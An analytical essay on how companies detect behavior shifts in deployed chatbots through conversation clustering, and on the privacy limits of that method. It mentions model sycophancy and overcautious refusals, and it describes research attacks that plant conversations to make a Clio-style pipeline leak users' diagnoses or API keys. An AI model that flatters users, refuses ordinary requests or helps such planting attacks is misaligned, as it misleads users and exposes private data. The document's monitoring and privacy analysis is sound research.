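Complaints are a poor measure of how common a problem is. Grush (2026), in *I used to love Claude*, describes Claude Sonnet 5 refusing to help with a story in which aliens cast doubt on religious history. When he tried the same prompts in a new conversation, the same model complied. One refusal is therefore weak evidence of how often the model refuses such requests.

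Grush's article included a reader poll on whether Claude had begun to push back harder. In 36 percent of the 168 votes, readers said it had become far too preachy. In 14 percent they said they had run into a problem once or twice, and in 39 percent they said they had seen no problem. People who click on an article about Claude getting worse are more likely than other users to think it has, so the poll can't be used to estimate the rate among all users, even with more votes from the same readership.

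Complaints also depend on what people have heard. After a widely read accusation of sabotage, users will examine mistakes they would have ignored a week earlier, so reports will increase even if the model makes no more mistakes than before. This affects a random sample of conversations much less, although users who have become suspicious may also talk to the model differently.

Aggregate counts can give a rate, and an analyst can break them down by date, server or setting, but only if the company records the relevant behavior. OpenAI's aggregate ratings, for example, favored the sycophantic model. The goblin investigation combined individual reports with counts. Complaints and a colleague's hunch suggested which words to count, and the counts showed where the habit was concentrated.

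Anthropic drew a similar lesson in September 2025, when it promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous checks on its production systems and better tools for investigating users' reports. Six months later its evaluations again failed to reproduce the problems users were reporting, this time in Claude Code. The new checks may have caught other faults without the public hearing of them, since a company has little reason to announce a problem it fixed before anyone complained.

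### Which kinds of shift a cluster view would show

Across these cases, the usefulness of request clusters depends mainly on whether the change follows the subject of the conversation:

| Kind of shift | Example | What request clusters would show | What would show it better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confined to one topic | Wrongly flagged Dungeons & Dragons chats | A clear difference in one cluster | Request clusters are well suited |
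| Stylistic | Goblins | Very little | Word counts, or clusters of answers |
| Intermittent | Misrouted requests | A tiny rise everywhere | Splitting replies by server |
| Tied to a setting or situation | Forgetfulness after an hour's pause | Little, unless the situation is common in one topic | Splitting sessions by that setting or situation |
| Spread over all topics | Sycophancy | A small rise in many clusters | One overall rate |

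Clustering conversations makes a shift harder to see if it is spread over all topics. Suppose needless agreement rises from 5 to 6 percent on every subject, and an analyst has 100,000 conversations from each period. Comparing the full samples clearly shows the change (z ≈ 10). But if the analyst divides them into 2,000 clusters, the average cluster contains 50 conversations from each period, and the expected number of cases in it rises only from 2.5 to 3, so no single cluster would stand out. Clustering makes a shift easier to see if it is confined to one topic, such as dog medicine.

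Clustering conversations by what went wrong, as Sheahan did at OpenAI, covers more of the behavior shifts in the table than clustering them by request, because forgetfulness and flattery can each form their own cluster. However, the researchers tested the method on differences they already knew existed between GPT models.

The published cases are also a selected sample, mostly faults that so many people noticed that the company had to explain them. Companies seldom write about shifts they caught and fixed quietly, so clustering may have found more than the published cases show. Shifts that affect only a few people, such as new refusals about medicine for dogs, may draw too few complaints to prompt a public explanation. The published cases therefore probably underrepresent changes confined to one topic, which are the kind that request clusters are best at finding.

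## How rare a change can a minimum cluster size hide?

Even a change confined to one topic appears only if its cluster meets the aggregation threshold. For any sample size, the threshold sets a minimum rate, and a behavior rarer than that will almost never appear as its own cluster. The number of clusters, the number of accounts and the choice of traffic can each raise this minimum.

### Calculating the floor

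Suppose an analyst samples N conversations, a share p of them show some behavior, and a cluster needs at least m conversations. The sample will contain about Np conversations with the behavior, so the analyst can expect to see it only if:

Np ≥ m, or p ≥ m/N

With 250,000 conversations, as in the 2026 outside studies, and a minimum cluster size of 50, a behavior that appears in less than 0.02 percent of conversations can't form its own cluster. With a minimum of 500, the threshold is 0.2 percent. Both figures are best cases because they assume that all the conversations with the behavior end up in the same cluster.

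At exactly 0.02 percent, the analyst should expect 50 conversations, but almost half of all samples will contain fewer. A behavior has to be somewhat more common than the floor before it appears reliably:

| True rate | Expected conversations in 250,000 | Chance of reaching 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 25 | Almost none |
| 0.015% | 37.5 | 3% |
| 0.02% | 50 | 52% |
| 0.025% | 62.5 | 95% |

When a behavior's expected cluster size is close to the minimum, chance alone can produce an apparent shift. If the minimum applies to each period separately, a behavior that stays at 0.02 percent has a one-in-four chance of being hidden before the update and visible after it, and the same chance of seeming to disappear.

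The threshold can also hide statistically significant changes. The rise from 24 conversations to 47 in the earlier example is significant in a single test, but both counts are below 50. The difference between the count needed for significance and the minimum cluster size is largest for new behaviors. If a behavior never occurred before the update, 18 conversations after it are enough for significance even among 2,000 tests (z ≈ 4.2). With a minimum of 50, the analyst needs almost three times as many to see the cluster.

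The minimum cluster size hardly matters for small changes in common behaviors. Detecting a rise from 1 to 1.1 percent takes about 160,000 conversations per period, and about 1,600 of the conversations from before the update will show the behavior. The minimum therefore interferes most with the search for new and rare behaviors, which is the main reason to cluster conversations instead of counting known categories.

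### Which minimums companies have published

Anthropic has not published the minimums for Clio's clusters. The figure of 50 comes from *CLIOPATRA*, a paper by outside researchers (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), which gives "fewer than 50 chats" as an example of a cluster that Clio would drop. The real minimum may be higher or lower.

Companies have stated a few minimums for other kinds of groups:

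| Data | Group | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Economic Index, January 2026 | Country | 200 conversations |
| Anthropic Economic Index, January 2026 | Region within a country | 100 conversations |
| OpenAI's study of ChatGPT usage | Group of users | 100 users |

Anthropic's *Data Documentation* (2026) gives the minimums for the Economic Index, the company's public data on the tasks people use Claude for. The ChatGPT study is *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, and the United Nations University reports its minimum. OpenAI has since started to publish monthly statistics called Signals. According to an OpenAI report on the data, Signals includes figures for regions such as US states only "where privacy thresholds allow", which makes it hard to work out how much is missing.

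None of these figures applies to clusters of requests, so they are only a rough guide.

Dividing the sample further raises the minimum share that a cluster must make up within each part. Suppose 4 percent of the 250,000 conversations are in Portuguese, and an update makes the model worse at Portuguese legal letters. A minimum cluster size of 50 hides anything that occurs in less than 0.5 percent of the 10,000 Portuguese conversations. If the sample is split equally between the periods before and after the update, that threshold doubles to 1 percent within each period.

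### A minimum number of accounts

Clio's threshold also requires a minimum number of distinct accounts. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, people contributed about 1.7 sessions each. At that rate, a cluster would need about 85 sessions to include 50 accounts, and the smallest cluster that could appear in a sample of 250,000 would grow from 0.02 to 0.034 percent of the sample.

The account minimum has a much larger effect when a few heavy users have most of the conversations on a topic. Suppose an update breaks the model's handling of an old file format that only 30 archivists still use, and the sample contains 600 of their conversations about it. That is twelve times the conversation minimum, but the cluster won't appear because it has fewer than the required 50 accounts.

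The minimum cluster size is meant to hide small groups like these 30 people with an unusual job, because a cluster could expose them. It also keeps one person's script from looking like a widespread problem. But an analyst who sees no cluster can't tell whether the model handles the old format well or too few people use it to form a cluster.

### The floor set by the number of clusters

Removing the threshold would not make every small group visible, because k-means has only k centers to distribute. It places them where they most reduce the total squared distance between conversations and their centers. Splitting s conversations from a cluster that contains n others reduces this total by:

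reduction = [s × n / (s + n)] × d²

Here d is the distance between the average position of the s conversations and that of the n others. Suppose k-means can either separate 25 conversations about dog medicine from 1,000 others about pets, or divide 1,000 spreadsheet conversations into two halves:

| Possible split | Sizes | Distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog medicine from other pet conversations | 25 and 1,000 | 5 | 610 |
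| Spreadsheet conversations into two halves | 500 and 500 | 2 | 1,000 |

Splitting the spreadsheet conversations reduces the total more, so the extra center is best used there, and dog medicine stays in the pet cluster. If there were 50 conversations about dog medicine, separating them would reduce the total by about 1,190, and they would get their own cluster. The outcome also depends on how distinctive a topic is, so the 25 conversations would get their own cluster if they were 7 units away instead of 5.

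Topics much smaller than the average cluster are therefore at risk of disappearing, though there is no exact size at which they do. When N conversations are divided into k clusters, the average cluster contains N/k conversations. Tamkin and colleagues assume 100 conversations per cluster in their cost estimate. At that ratio, a sample of 250,000 conversations would have 2,500 clusters, and the average cluster would contain 0.04 percent of the sample.

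Anthropic keeps its values of k secret, so outside readers can't calculate how rare a change Clio's results could have revealed. The lower limit set by k applies even to safety investigations, which have no aggregation threshold.

Raising k only partly solves the problem, because it can split one behavior among several clusters. Anthropic notes that differences in how Claude words its summaries can also cause such splits. If 120 conversations about dog medicine are split equally among three clusters called "pet dosing", "allergy in dogs" and "veterinary advice", each has 40, and a minimum of 50 suppresses all three. An even split among three clusters triples the floor.

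### What suppression does to a comparison

Suppose an analyst takes equal samples from before and after an update, and a cluster has 60 conversations after it. For the earlier period, the analyst knows only that there were fewer than 50. The hidden number makes a great difference:

| Conversations before (hidden) | Conversations after | Change | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 60 | Up 22% | 1.1 |
| 40 | 60 | Up 50% | 2.0 |
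| 20 | 60 | Tripled | 4.5 |
| 0 | 60 | New | 7.7 |

The first row could easily be due to chance, but the last is strong evidence of something new. If the analyst treats every hidden number as zero, a cluster that grows from 49 to 50 will look like a new behavior.

It is safer to assume the largest possible hidden number, 49. The cluster then needs at least 71 conversations after the update to pass a single test, and at least 101 if the analyst is testing 2,000 clusters. Many real changes will fail under this assumption, including a behavior that went from 0 to 60 conversations.

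The same problem arises when a topic shrinks. If a cluster falls from 60 conversations to "fewer than 50", people may have stopped asking because the new model refuses, or the count may have dropped to 49 by chance.

Clustering both periods together helps because the minimum can then apply to the combined cluster. A cluster with 24 conversations from before the update and 47 from after it has 71 in total, so its name and total size will appear. Anthropic also suppresses intersections with too few users, so the count for each period may still be missing. An intersection is a set of conversations that share two properties, such as being about pets and containing a refusal.

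A minimum cluster size can hide a behavior shift even on a popular topic. Suppose the minimum is 50, and a topic cluster contains 1,000 conversations from each period, all from different accounts. If refusals rise from 20 to 40, the rise is significant in a single test (z ≈ 2.6), but both counts are below the minimum, so the refusals don't appear as their own cluster.

### Recovering hidden counts by subtraction

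In this example, the analyst can work out the missing numbers. If every conversation either contains a refusal or doesn't, and the output lists 980 and 960 conversations without one, the remaining 20 and 40 must contain one. Anthropic gives a similar example, in which a cluster of 100 conversations is 70 percent "low" frustration and 29 percent "medium", so the remaining conversation must be "high". The company does not consider this a privacy harm in itself, but it would if the count helped reveal something about an identifiable person or a small group.

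Subtraction works less well with more categories. Suppose the possible answers are "answered fully", "answered with a warning", "answered in part" and "refused". If the last three are all below the minimum, the analyst can calculate only their sum. The sum would stay the same if the model stopped giving warnings and refused those requests instead.

For each task in the Economic Index, Anthropic puts the answers it filtered for privacy in the same category, "not_classified", as those that could not be classified. The size of this category is therefore only an upper limit on the number of hidden answers. It may still be worth watching, because a rise from 3 to 6 percent of one task after an update could mean that a rare kind of response has become more common, or that the classifier has become less reliable.

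### When small clusters are merged

OpenAI, like Anthropic, merges small groups. In its Signals data, it combines rare work activities into "Other IWA" (IWA stands for "intermediate work activity", a category in a US classification of jobs). OpenAI says it does this for privacy and robustness.

Merging dilutes any change in a small cluster. Suppose 25 conversations about dog medicine from each period end up in a merged cluster with 175 others, and the model refuses 4 of the others in both periods. The analyst can recover the refusal counts by subtraction:

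| Change in refusals about dog medicine | Refusals in the merged cluster | z in the merged cluster | z for dog medicine alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 25 of 25 | From 4 to 29 of 200 | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| From 1 to 10 of 25 | From 5 to 14 of 200 | 2.1 | 3.1 |

A complete switch from answering to refusing remains visible even among 2,000 tests. The partial change nearly disappears into the normal variation of the merged cluster. In both cases the cluster's name will probably be vague, such as "Get advice on animals and outdoor hobbies", which gives the analyst little idea where the new refusals are.

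### Gaps that do not depend on size

Some changes stay hidden no matter how common they are. Clio removes names from summaries and drops clusters that are too specific. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that this may hide important clusters, including discussions about some public figures or organizations. If an update made the model harsher toward one politician, thousands of conversations might show the change, but Clio would probably group them under a general politics heading with conversations about politicians the model treats the same as before.

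In the 2026 outside studies, Anthropic's staff also reviewed every open-ended cluster by hand before the researchers received it:

| Research group | Clusters redacted or removed | Conversations in those clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

These clusters were larger than average, and more than twice as large in the Stanford study. Anthropic shared most clusters about misuse but redacted those that described how users got around its safeguards. This affected few clusters, but if an update made the model easier to trick, Anthropic would redact a cluster describing the new trick, and outsiders could miss the change. Anthropic told the researchers which clusters it had altered and why, and it passes evidence of misuse to its own safety team.

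Other conversations never enter the sample:

| Data | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Outside studies of Claude.ai, 2026 | Free, Pro and Max plans | Team, Enterprise and API customers |
| Outside study of Claude Code, 2026 | Consumers who let Anthropic use their data to improve its models | Other consumers; Team, Enterprise and API customers |
| Anthropic Economic Index, January 2026 | Free and Pro plans; a sample of API traffic | Any breakdown of API traffic by country |
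| OpenAI Signals | Consumer accounts with a stated age of 18 or over | Enterprise messages, deleted conversations, banned accounts, users who opted out of training |

Other companies' software sends requests to a model through the API. If nearly all requests for some task, such as sorting insurance claims, come from businesses, an update could make the model worse at that task without affecting a sample of consumer conversations. Anthropic runs Clio on some API traffic for safety investigations, but excludes certain accounts, including trusted organizations with "zero retention" agreements.

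A model's behavior can also affect which conversations a sample leaves out. Signals omits deleted conversations and those from banned accounts, according to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*. If a new model is easier to misuse, OpenAI may ban more accounts, which would remove some evidence of that misuse from the data. People may also be more likely to delete conversations that went badly.

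### What higher minimums would cost

Anthropic has not said how far it will raise the minimum number of users per cluster in future studies. The table shows the effect of several possible minimums, assuming each conversation comes from a different account. The last column shows how many conversations must be sampled for a behavior that occurs in 0.01 percent of them to have a 95 percent chance of reaching the minimum.

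| Minimum | Expected floor in 250,000 conversations | Rate visible 95% of the time | Sample needed for a rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02% | 0.025% | 620,000 |
| 100 | 0.04% | 0.047% | 1.2 million |
| 200 | 0.08% | 0.090% | 2.2 million |
| 500 | 0.2% | 0.21% | 5.4 million |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 0.42% | 10.5 million |

On a service with ten million conversations a day, a minimum of 500 would hide behaviors that occur in nearly 20,000 conversations every day.

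A higher minimum also limits the number of clusters. A sample of 250,000 conversations can contain at most 5,000 clusters if the minimum is 50, but only 500 if the minimum is 500. Clusters of requests would have to become broader, more like "pet care" than "medicine for dogs".

In January 2026, Anthropic's Economic Index counted over 3,000 different work tasks on Claude.ai, and the ten most common made up 24 percent of the sampled conversations. The other tasks averaged about 0.025 percent each, or about 64 conversations in a sample of 250,000, which is barely above a minimum cluster size of 50. With a minimum of 500, a task would need 0.2 percent of the sample, and at most 380 of the less common tasks could have that much. At least 2,600 of the 3,000 tasks, or about 87 percent, would fall below the minimum.

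A larger sample can make up for a higher minimum cluster size. The largest sample in the 2024 Clio paper had about 2.28 million conversations. In a sample that large, with a minimum of 500, a behavior is reliably visible if it occurs in at least 0.024 percent of conversations. That is about the same threshold as a minimum of 50 gives in a sample of 250,000. Clustering 5.4 million conversations on one facet would cost about $2,600 at 2024 prices.

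### When a larger sample helps

Doubling the sample halves the floor only if the minimum stays the same and k grows with the sample. If k stays at 2,500, the average cluster always contains 0.04 percent of the conversations. The 25 conversations about dog medicine become 50, but the 1,000 about other pets and the 1,000 about spreadsheets each become 2,000. All the reductions in squared distance double too, so k-means will make the same choice as before. According to Tamkin and colleagues, Anthropic adjusts k to the size of the dataset, so larger samples should help, though by an unknown amount.

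The number of people who encounter the behavior also sets a limit. Suppose A accounts each have c conversations that show it, and the analyst samples a fraction f of all conversations. The expected number of these accounts in the sample is:

accounts in sample = A × [1 − (1 − f)^c]

If 200 accounts have ten conversations each, a 1 percent sample should include about 19 of those accounts. A 10 percent sample should include about 130, enough to meet a minimum of 50 or 100. But the number of accounts in the sample can never exceed A, so the 30 archivists will remain hidden even if the analyst includes every conversation on the service.

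A short fault can also produce too few cases to form a cluster. A service with ten million conversations a day has about 417,000 in an hour. If a fault lasts one hour and affects 0.01 percent of them, it produces about 42 cases, fewer than a minimum cluster size of 50. Extending the period to a week would add ordinary conversations but no more cases. For a fault that continues, a longer period does add cases, but the company finds out later, and users have more time to change what they ask.

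A larger sample doesn't help detect changes in traffic that the company excludes or in behavior that no facet records. It also doesn't help detect rarer changes if the company raises the minimum cluster size in proportion to the sample.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio does not help to find very uncommon events, even when one of them, such as an isolated case of extreme misuse, could do great harm. They also warn that Clio cannot prove that a behavior is absent. If an analyst finds no new cluster after an update, they can conclude at most that no change was both common enough and distinctive enough to form one.

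## How much privacy do thresholds and redaction provide?

An aggregation threshold can hide a rare behavior shift, so a company needs to know how much privacy the threshold provides. Three tests from 2026 produced very different results, mainly because they were based on different assumptions about the attacker.

### Hiding in a group

Aggregation thresholds are based on k-anonymity, which Sweeney (2002) defined for tables of personal records. A table is k-anonymous if each person's record matches at least k − 1 others in every detail that an outsider could look up elsewhere, such as birth date, sex and postal code.

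Sweeney showed why this matters with medical records that a Massachusetts agency had shared without names. They covered about 135,000 state employees and their families, including the governor, William Weld. Sweeney bought the voter list for Weld's city for $20. Six voters had Weld's date of birth, three of them were men, and only Weld lived in his postal code. His date of birth, sex and postal code were therefore enough to identify his medical records. If at least 50 people had shared each combination of these details, Sweeney could not have narrowed the records to fewer than 50 people.

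A group can meet the minimum and still reveal private information about its members. In Sweeney's example of a table with k = 2, two Black women born in 1965 live in the same postal area, and both have hypertension. Anyone who knows that a particular woman is in this group learns her diagnosis without knowing which record is hers.

Every cluster of conversations has this weakness, because its name describes what its members have in common. Anyone who knows that a user is in a cluster called "Get advice on filing for bankruptcy" knows what that user asked about. Users are protected only as long as nobody can tell who is in which cluster.

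Random sampling makes it much harder to identify the people in a cluster. Suppose an analyst samples 250,000 conversations from a month on a service with ten million a day, which is one in 1,200. A cluster of 50 then represents about 60,000 conversations, and a reader can't tell which of them the analyst drew. Even a low minimum cluster size therefore hides each member among many similar conversations, as long as the reader doesn't know the members.

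### When an attacker controls part of the group

If an attacker already knows 49 members of a group of 50, or has created their accounts, only one unknown person is left. More generally, if the minimum group size is *k* and the attacker knows or has planted *a* of the members, the group can contain as few as *k* − *a* unknown people.

In *Locality-Sensitive Hashing Does Not Guarantee Privacy!*, Turati, Kubicek and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this weakness in FLoC, an advertising system Google tested in 2021. FLoC grouped Chrome users with similar browsing histories and showed advertisers only each user's group number. The trial had about 33,000 groups of at least 2,000 users each.

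FLoC split a group whenever both parts would still meet the minimum size, and it could not distinguish real users from fake ones. An attacker could therefore add fake users until the system split off a group containing only a few real people. The minimum of 2,000 users did little to prevent this, because the researchers' program could generate dozens of suitable fake histories per second. They tested the attack on a movie dataset, and Google no longer uses FLoC.

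### When descriptions quote users

An attacker doesn't need fake accounts if the cluster descriptions repeat what users wrote. Mehta (2026) tested this in *CanaryBench* with 3,000 synthetic conversations on 24 topics. About 60 percent contained a "canary", a planted string such as an invented email address or phone number. After k-means grouped the conversations, a program described each cluster by quoting examples from it. The descriptions leaked canaries in 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any.

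Mehta then dropped clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and used a program to delete text that looked like an email address, phone number or similar identifier. The leaks fell to zero, and the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32.

Mehta tested the two safeguards only together, but redaction appears to have prevented most of the leaks. The threshold removed 22 clusters. Even if all 22 had leaked in the run without safeguards, at least 28 of the other 32 must have leaked in that run too, assuming both runs formed the same clusters. Raising the minimum cluster size would not have prevented those leaks, because a quoted email address is just as visible in a cluster of 2,500 conversations as in one of 25.

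The threshold also removed many topics for little measured benefit. The 22 clusters it removed were 41 percent of the total but contained only about 7 percent of the canaries, so they probably contained a similarly small share of the conversations.

Finding zero leaks is weaker evidence than it seems, because the program deleted the same kinds of text that the test counted. Mehta acknowledges that such a program misses paraphrased details and descriptions that point to one person. In Clio, a language model writes the descriptions from summaries that should already omit names, so CanaryBench is more a warning about simpler systems than a test of Clio.

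### An attack on a copy of Clio

Annamalai and colleagues tested Clio's design more directly in *CLIOPATRA*, a paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2026, first posted in March 2026. They attacked their own copy of Clio, built from its published description, rather than Anthropic's system. Their attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the person's disease. The attacker plants conversations designed to join the target's cluster and to make the models include private details in the cluster's description.

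The researchers created 100 synthetic medical conversations and added them one at a time to a sample of 1,000 WildChat conversations. They set the minimum cluster size at 50 and repeated the test with four families of language model:

| Models used in the copy of Clio | How often the attacker named the right disease |
|---|---|
| None (guessing from age, gender and symptom) | 22% |
| Claude | 39% |
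| Llama | 42% |
| Gemma | 44% |
| Qwen | 81% |

The Claude result is the most relevant to Anthropic's system. It includes some lucky guesses, since the attacker guesses whenever the clusters reveal nothing. If those guesses are right 22 percent of the time, the attacker learned the disease from the clusters for about a fifth of the targets. The paper's headline figure comes from the Qwen version, where the attacker can extract the disease from up to 65 percent of chats with near certainty.

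Redaction had left much of this information in the summaries even before the attack. Claude's summaries of the medical conversations mentioned the disease in 49 percent of cases, the person's gender in 53 percent and their age in 22 percent. A disease alone does not identify anyone, and an analyst studying health questions would want to see it, but the attack can extract only what the summaries retain.

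One possible objection is that Clio's prompts tell the model to leave out names, places and contact details, but don't mention ages or diseases. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the privacy promised in the Clio paper is broader than that. They also tested programming conversations that contained API keys, the secret codes that give software access to a service. The attacker, who knew the company's name and the type of app, extracted the key from 56 of 100 conversations. However, the invented users had asked the assistant to reproduce the key exactly, which probably made it more likely to remain in the summary.

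### Fewer leaks in larger samples

The attack worked much less often when the researchers added more conversations. In this test, the attacker knew five symptoms and named a disease only when a cluster revealed it. With the Claude models, the results were:

| Conversations in the sample | Diseases extracted, out of 100 targets |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26 |
| 10,000 | 8 |
| 100,000 | 2 |

The number of clusters probably explains much of the decline. The researchers kept the average cluster at 50 conversations, so the smallest sample had about 20 clusters and the largest about 2,000. Most medical questions end up together when there are 20 clusters, but with 2,000, a small difference in wording can separate the planted conversations from the target's.

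With two successes in 100 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 7 percent. Annamalai and colleagues argue that exposing even a handful of people is a serious breach, because privacy should be judged by the worst case. They consider systems like Clio inherently unsafe for samples of 1,000 or 10,000 conversations. This matters most for smaller companies, which may have only that many conversations to cluster.

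### What the automated auditor missed

Annamalai and colleagues gave Clio's privacy auditor 163 descriptions from which their attacker had confidently extracted a disease. The auditor flagged none of them and gave 57.7 percent the best possible privacy score. Using a stronger model as the auditor made no difference.

This is compatible with the 98 percent accuracy that Tamkin and colleagues measured. The auditor is instructed to check whether a text could identify someone, and a description of an older man with a kidney infection fits a great many people. The description becomes identifying only if the attacker knows that the cluster contains just one real person. Better instructions about wording would not solve the problem, because the auditor receives only the cluster's name and description, not the accounts behind them.

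Human reviewers could miss it for the same reason. The researchers also tried a version of the attack that kept age and gender out of most descriptions. With the Claude models, this version succeeded 64 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the original and 50 percent for guessing.

### An audit of real clusters

The specialists at Imperial College London's AI Security and Privacy Lab, which mainly studies privacy from an attacker's point of view, worked with real results. Anthropic gave them the clusters from the 2026 outside studies, $1,000 in Claude credits with an offer of more, and a threat model, a document describing what an attacker might want and be able to do.

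The threat model lists four harms:

| Harm | Anthropic's example |
|---|---|
| Linking a named person to their use of Claude | Showing that someone discussed their bankruptcy with it |
| Learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person | Inferring a serious medical condition |
| Learning something about a small group | A fact about the members of one local congregation |
| Linking an organization to a non-public activity | A company's unannounced product plans |

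An attack can succeed without finding any names. Anthropic considers narrowing a cluster to twenty people much worse if those people want to end a relationship than if they like swimming.

In two weeks, the specialists caused none of these harms. This is good evidence that a competent outsider can't easily identify users from the published clusters, but weaker evidence about someone who has more time or who already knows a lot about a particular user. The audit also can't show how much the threshold contributed, because Anthropic's staff had reviewed every cluster by hand first.

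The audit did not cover planted conversations. The threat model assumes an attacker who uses only what Anthropic publishes, so the specialists' failure to identify anyone doesn't contradict *CLIOPATRA*.

The specialists could link one cluster to an open-source project because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Many unrelated people used the project, so this exposed no one. Anthropic plans to raise the minimums, but that would prevent such links only for tools with too few users to meet them. The company also plans to have Claude reuse less of the original phrasing in its descriptions, which would address the cause more directly without hiding any behavior shifts.

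### Could someone plant conversations in a real study?

Anthropic considers an attack using planted conversations possible but far too difficult for the likely reward. It publishes the sampling dates only after a study, so an attacker would not know when to plant conversations or what the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to survive random sampling, form a cluster above the minimum size, and get past automated and human review.

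Annamalai and colleagues answer that outsiders already send huge numbers of conversations to Claude, citing Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). That report describes how operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used Claude's answers to train their own models. Between May and July 2026, the operators had over 151 million exchanges with Claude, peaking at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, they switched to another. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes earlier campaigns by three other companies that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

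An attacker with such resources could plant conversations continuously, so it would not need to know the sampling dates. But those companies had a strong commercial motive, and learning one stranger's diagnosis is worth much less to an attacker. Such campaigns also rely partly on stolen API keys, and the 2026 studies excluded API traffic.

Planting more conversations also can't make the analyst sample the target's own conversation. If the analyst samples one in 1,200 conversations, and the attack then works 2 percent of the time, the chance of exposing a particular conversation is about one in 60,000 per study. The real figure depends on the size of the service and the attacker's skill, and could be quite different. Still, this estimate suggests that on a large service, random sampling protects users from this attack more than the threshold does.

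The privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines, writing as Ted, makes a similar point in *Research highlight*. He criticizes Anthropic's original privacy analysis for overlooking planted conversations, a weakness of k-anonymity that researchers have known about for decades. But he says Clio may not need a formal guarantee in practice, because Anthropic samples conversations and wasn't publishing the data. He wrote this soon after *CLIOPATRA* appeared, but in August 2026 Anthropic published the clusters from the outside studies, so an attacker can now see results of this kind without an employee's help.

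*Robust active attacks on social graphs* (2018) showed that an attacker who planted a small number of fake accounts in a social network could identify users in the published data, even after the publisher had altered the data to prevent this. According to the paper, researchers had previously dismissed planted accounts as unfeasible or easy to detect.

### What a higher minimum costs the attacker

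A higher minimum forces an attacker to plant more conversations, but it also hides more from the analyst. Suppose an attacker has 3,500 accounts, as in the Alibaba campaign, and the analyst again samples one conversation in 1,200. The attacker then needs roughly this many conversations for enough accounts to appear in the sample:

| Minimum accounts per cluster | Conversations to plant | Time at 3 million a day | Rarest behavior the analyst can expect to see |
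|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60,000 | Half an hour | 0.02% |
| 500 | 650,000 | 5 hours | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 million | 11 hours | 0.4% |

Raising the minimum from 50 to 500 would stop someone who can manage only a few dozen accounts, but it would hardly slow an operation of this size.

Other defenses hide less information. A company can leave out accounts it has identified as fraudulent, much as OpenAI omits banned accounts from Signals. Removing near-duplicates would also make it harder to plant conversations, although Annamalai and colleagues point out that an attacker could reword them.

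A company can also publish counts in fixed categories instead of written descriptions. Annamalai and colleagues think an attacker is unlikely to be able to extract free-form details from OpenAI's ChatGPT study, which used only predefined labels. An attacker could still plant accounts to bring a small group up to that study's minimum of 100 users, and so learn which labels the group's real members received. But if the only label is whether the model refused, the attacker would learn very little about anyone, and an analyst could still see a change in refusals.

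## What would a formal privacy guarantee cost?

Differential privacy limits how much any one conversation can affect the published results, no matter what an attacker knows about the others. Unlike a minimum cluster size, it holds even against an attacker who controls most of a cluster, as in the attack by Annamalai and colleagues. A company achieves this by adding random noise, which barely affects counts in categories chosen in advance. The noise distorts the results much more if the company wants to discover new categories, protect everything a person has written, or repeat the analysis every week.

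### The definition

Let D be a set of conversations and D′ the same set with one conversation added or removed. An analysis M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results E:

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

Epsilon (ε), the privacy parameter, limits how far one conversation can shift the odds of any result. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about bankruptcy. Without their conversation, the published clusters would have a 10 percent chance of including one on that subject. The table shows how far the conversation could raise that chance, leaving δ aside:

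| ε | e^ε | Highest possible chance with the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 27% |
| 5 | 148 | 99% |
| 17 | 24 million | Almost 100% |

These are worst cases, and a real analysis may reveal far less. But if ε is 5 or more, the definition alone guarantees very little privacy.

Delta (δ) limits the probability of results that would be impossible without the conversation. If only one person has asked about a topic, the other conversations cannot produce a category for it. Since e^ε × 0 is 0, the category can appear with a probability of at most δ, which is often set to one in a million.

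Knop and Liu explain two rules that Google's system relies on. Anything computed from a private result alone is also private, so a language model can rewrite the result freely. But if a company runs two analyses on the same conversations, it has to add their values of ε.

### How Urania works

Google's clustering system, Urania, applies these rules in five steps, which Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, describe:

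1. A language model summarizes each conversation in up to 20 words, and an embedding model turns the summary into 768 numbers.
2. A private version of k-means adds noise while it looks for cluster centers. The company assigns each conversation to the nearest center but never publishes the assignments.
3. The company adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops clusters whose noisy size is below a minimum.
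4. For a sample of conversations from each remaining cluster, a language model picks up to five keywords each from a list of about 200. The company adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most common keywords.
5. A language model writes the cluster's title and description from those keywords alone.

Urania differs most from Clio in the last step. In Clio, the model that names a cluster reads 50 summaries, and an attacker can hide instructions in a summary. A planted conversation in Urania contributes at most five keywords from the list.

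The short list also makes descriptions vague. "Pets" might be among 200 keywords for all of a chatbot's traffic, but "antihistamines for dogs" almost certainly would not. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether the assistant speaks Russian. The comparison system, which has no formal privacy guarantee, puts the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania puts it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

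### What Urania lost

Liu and colleagues ran Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M and compared its summaries with those of a simplified copy of Clio. They measured what share of the topics in the copy's summaries also appeared in Urania's. The totals for ε below include 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for building the keyword list:

| Total ε | Clusters | Share of topics recovered | Judge preferred Urania's summary |
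|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | – | 0.907 | – |
| 17 | About 3,700 | 0.723 | 62% |
| 14 | About 3,300 | 0.461 | 65% |
| 8 | – | 0.271 | 69% |
| 5 | About 300 | 0.078 | 64% |

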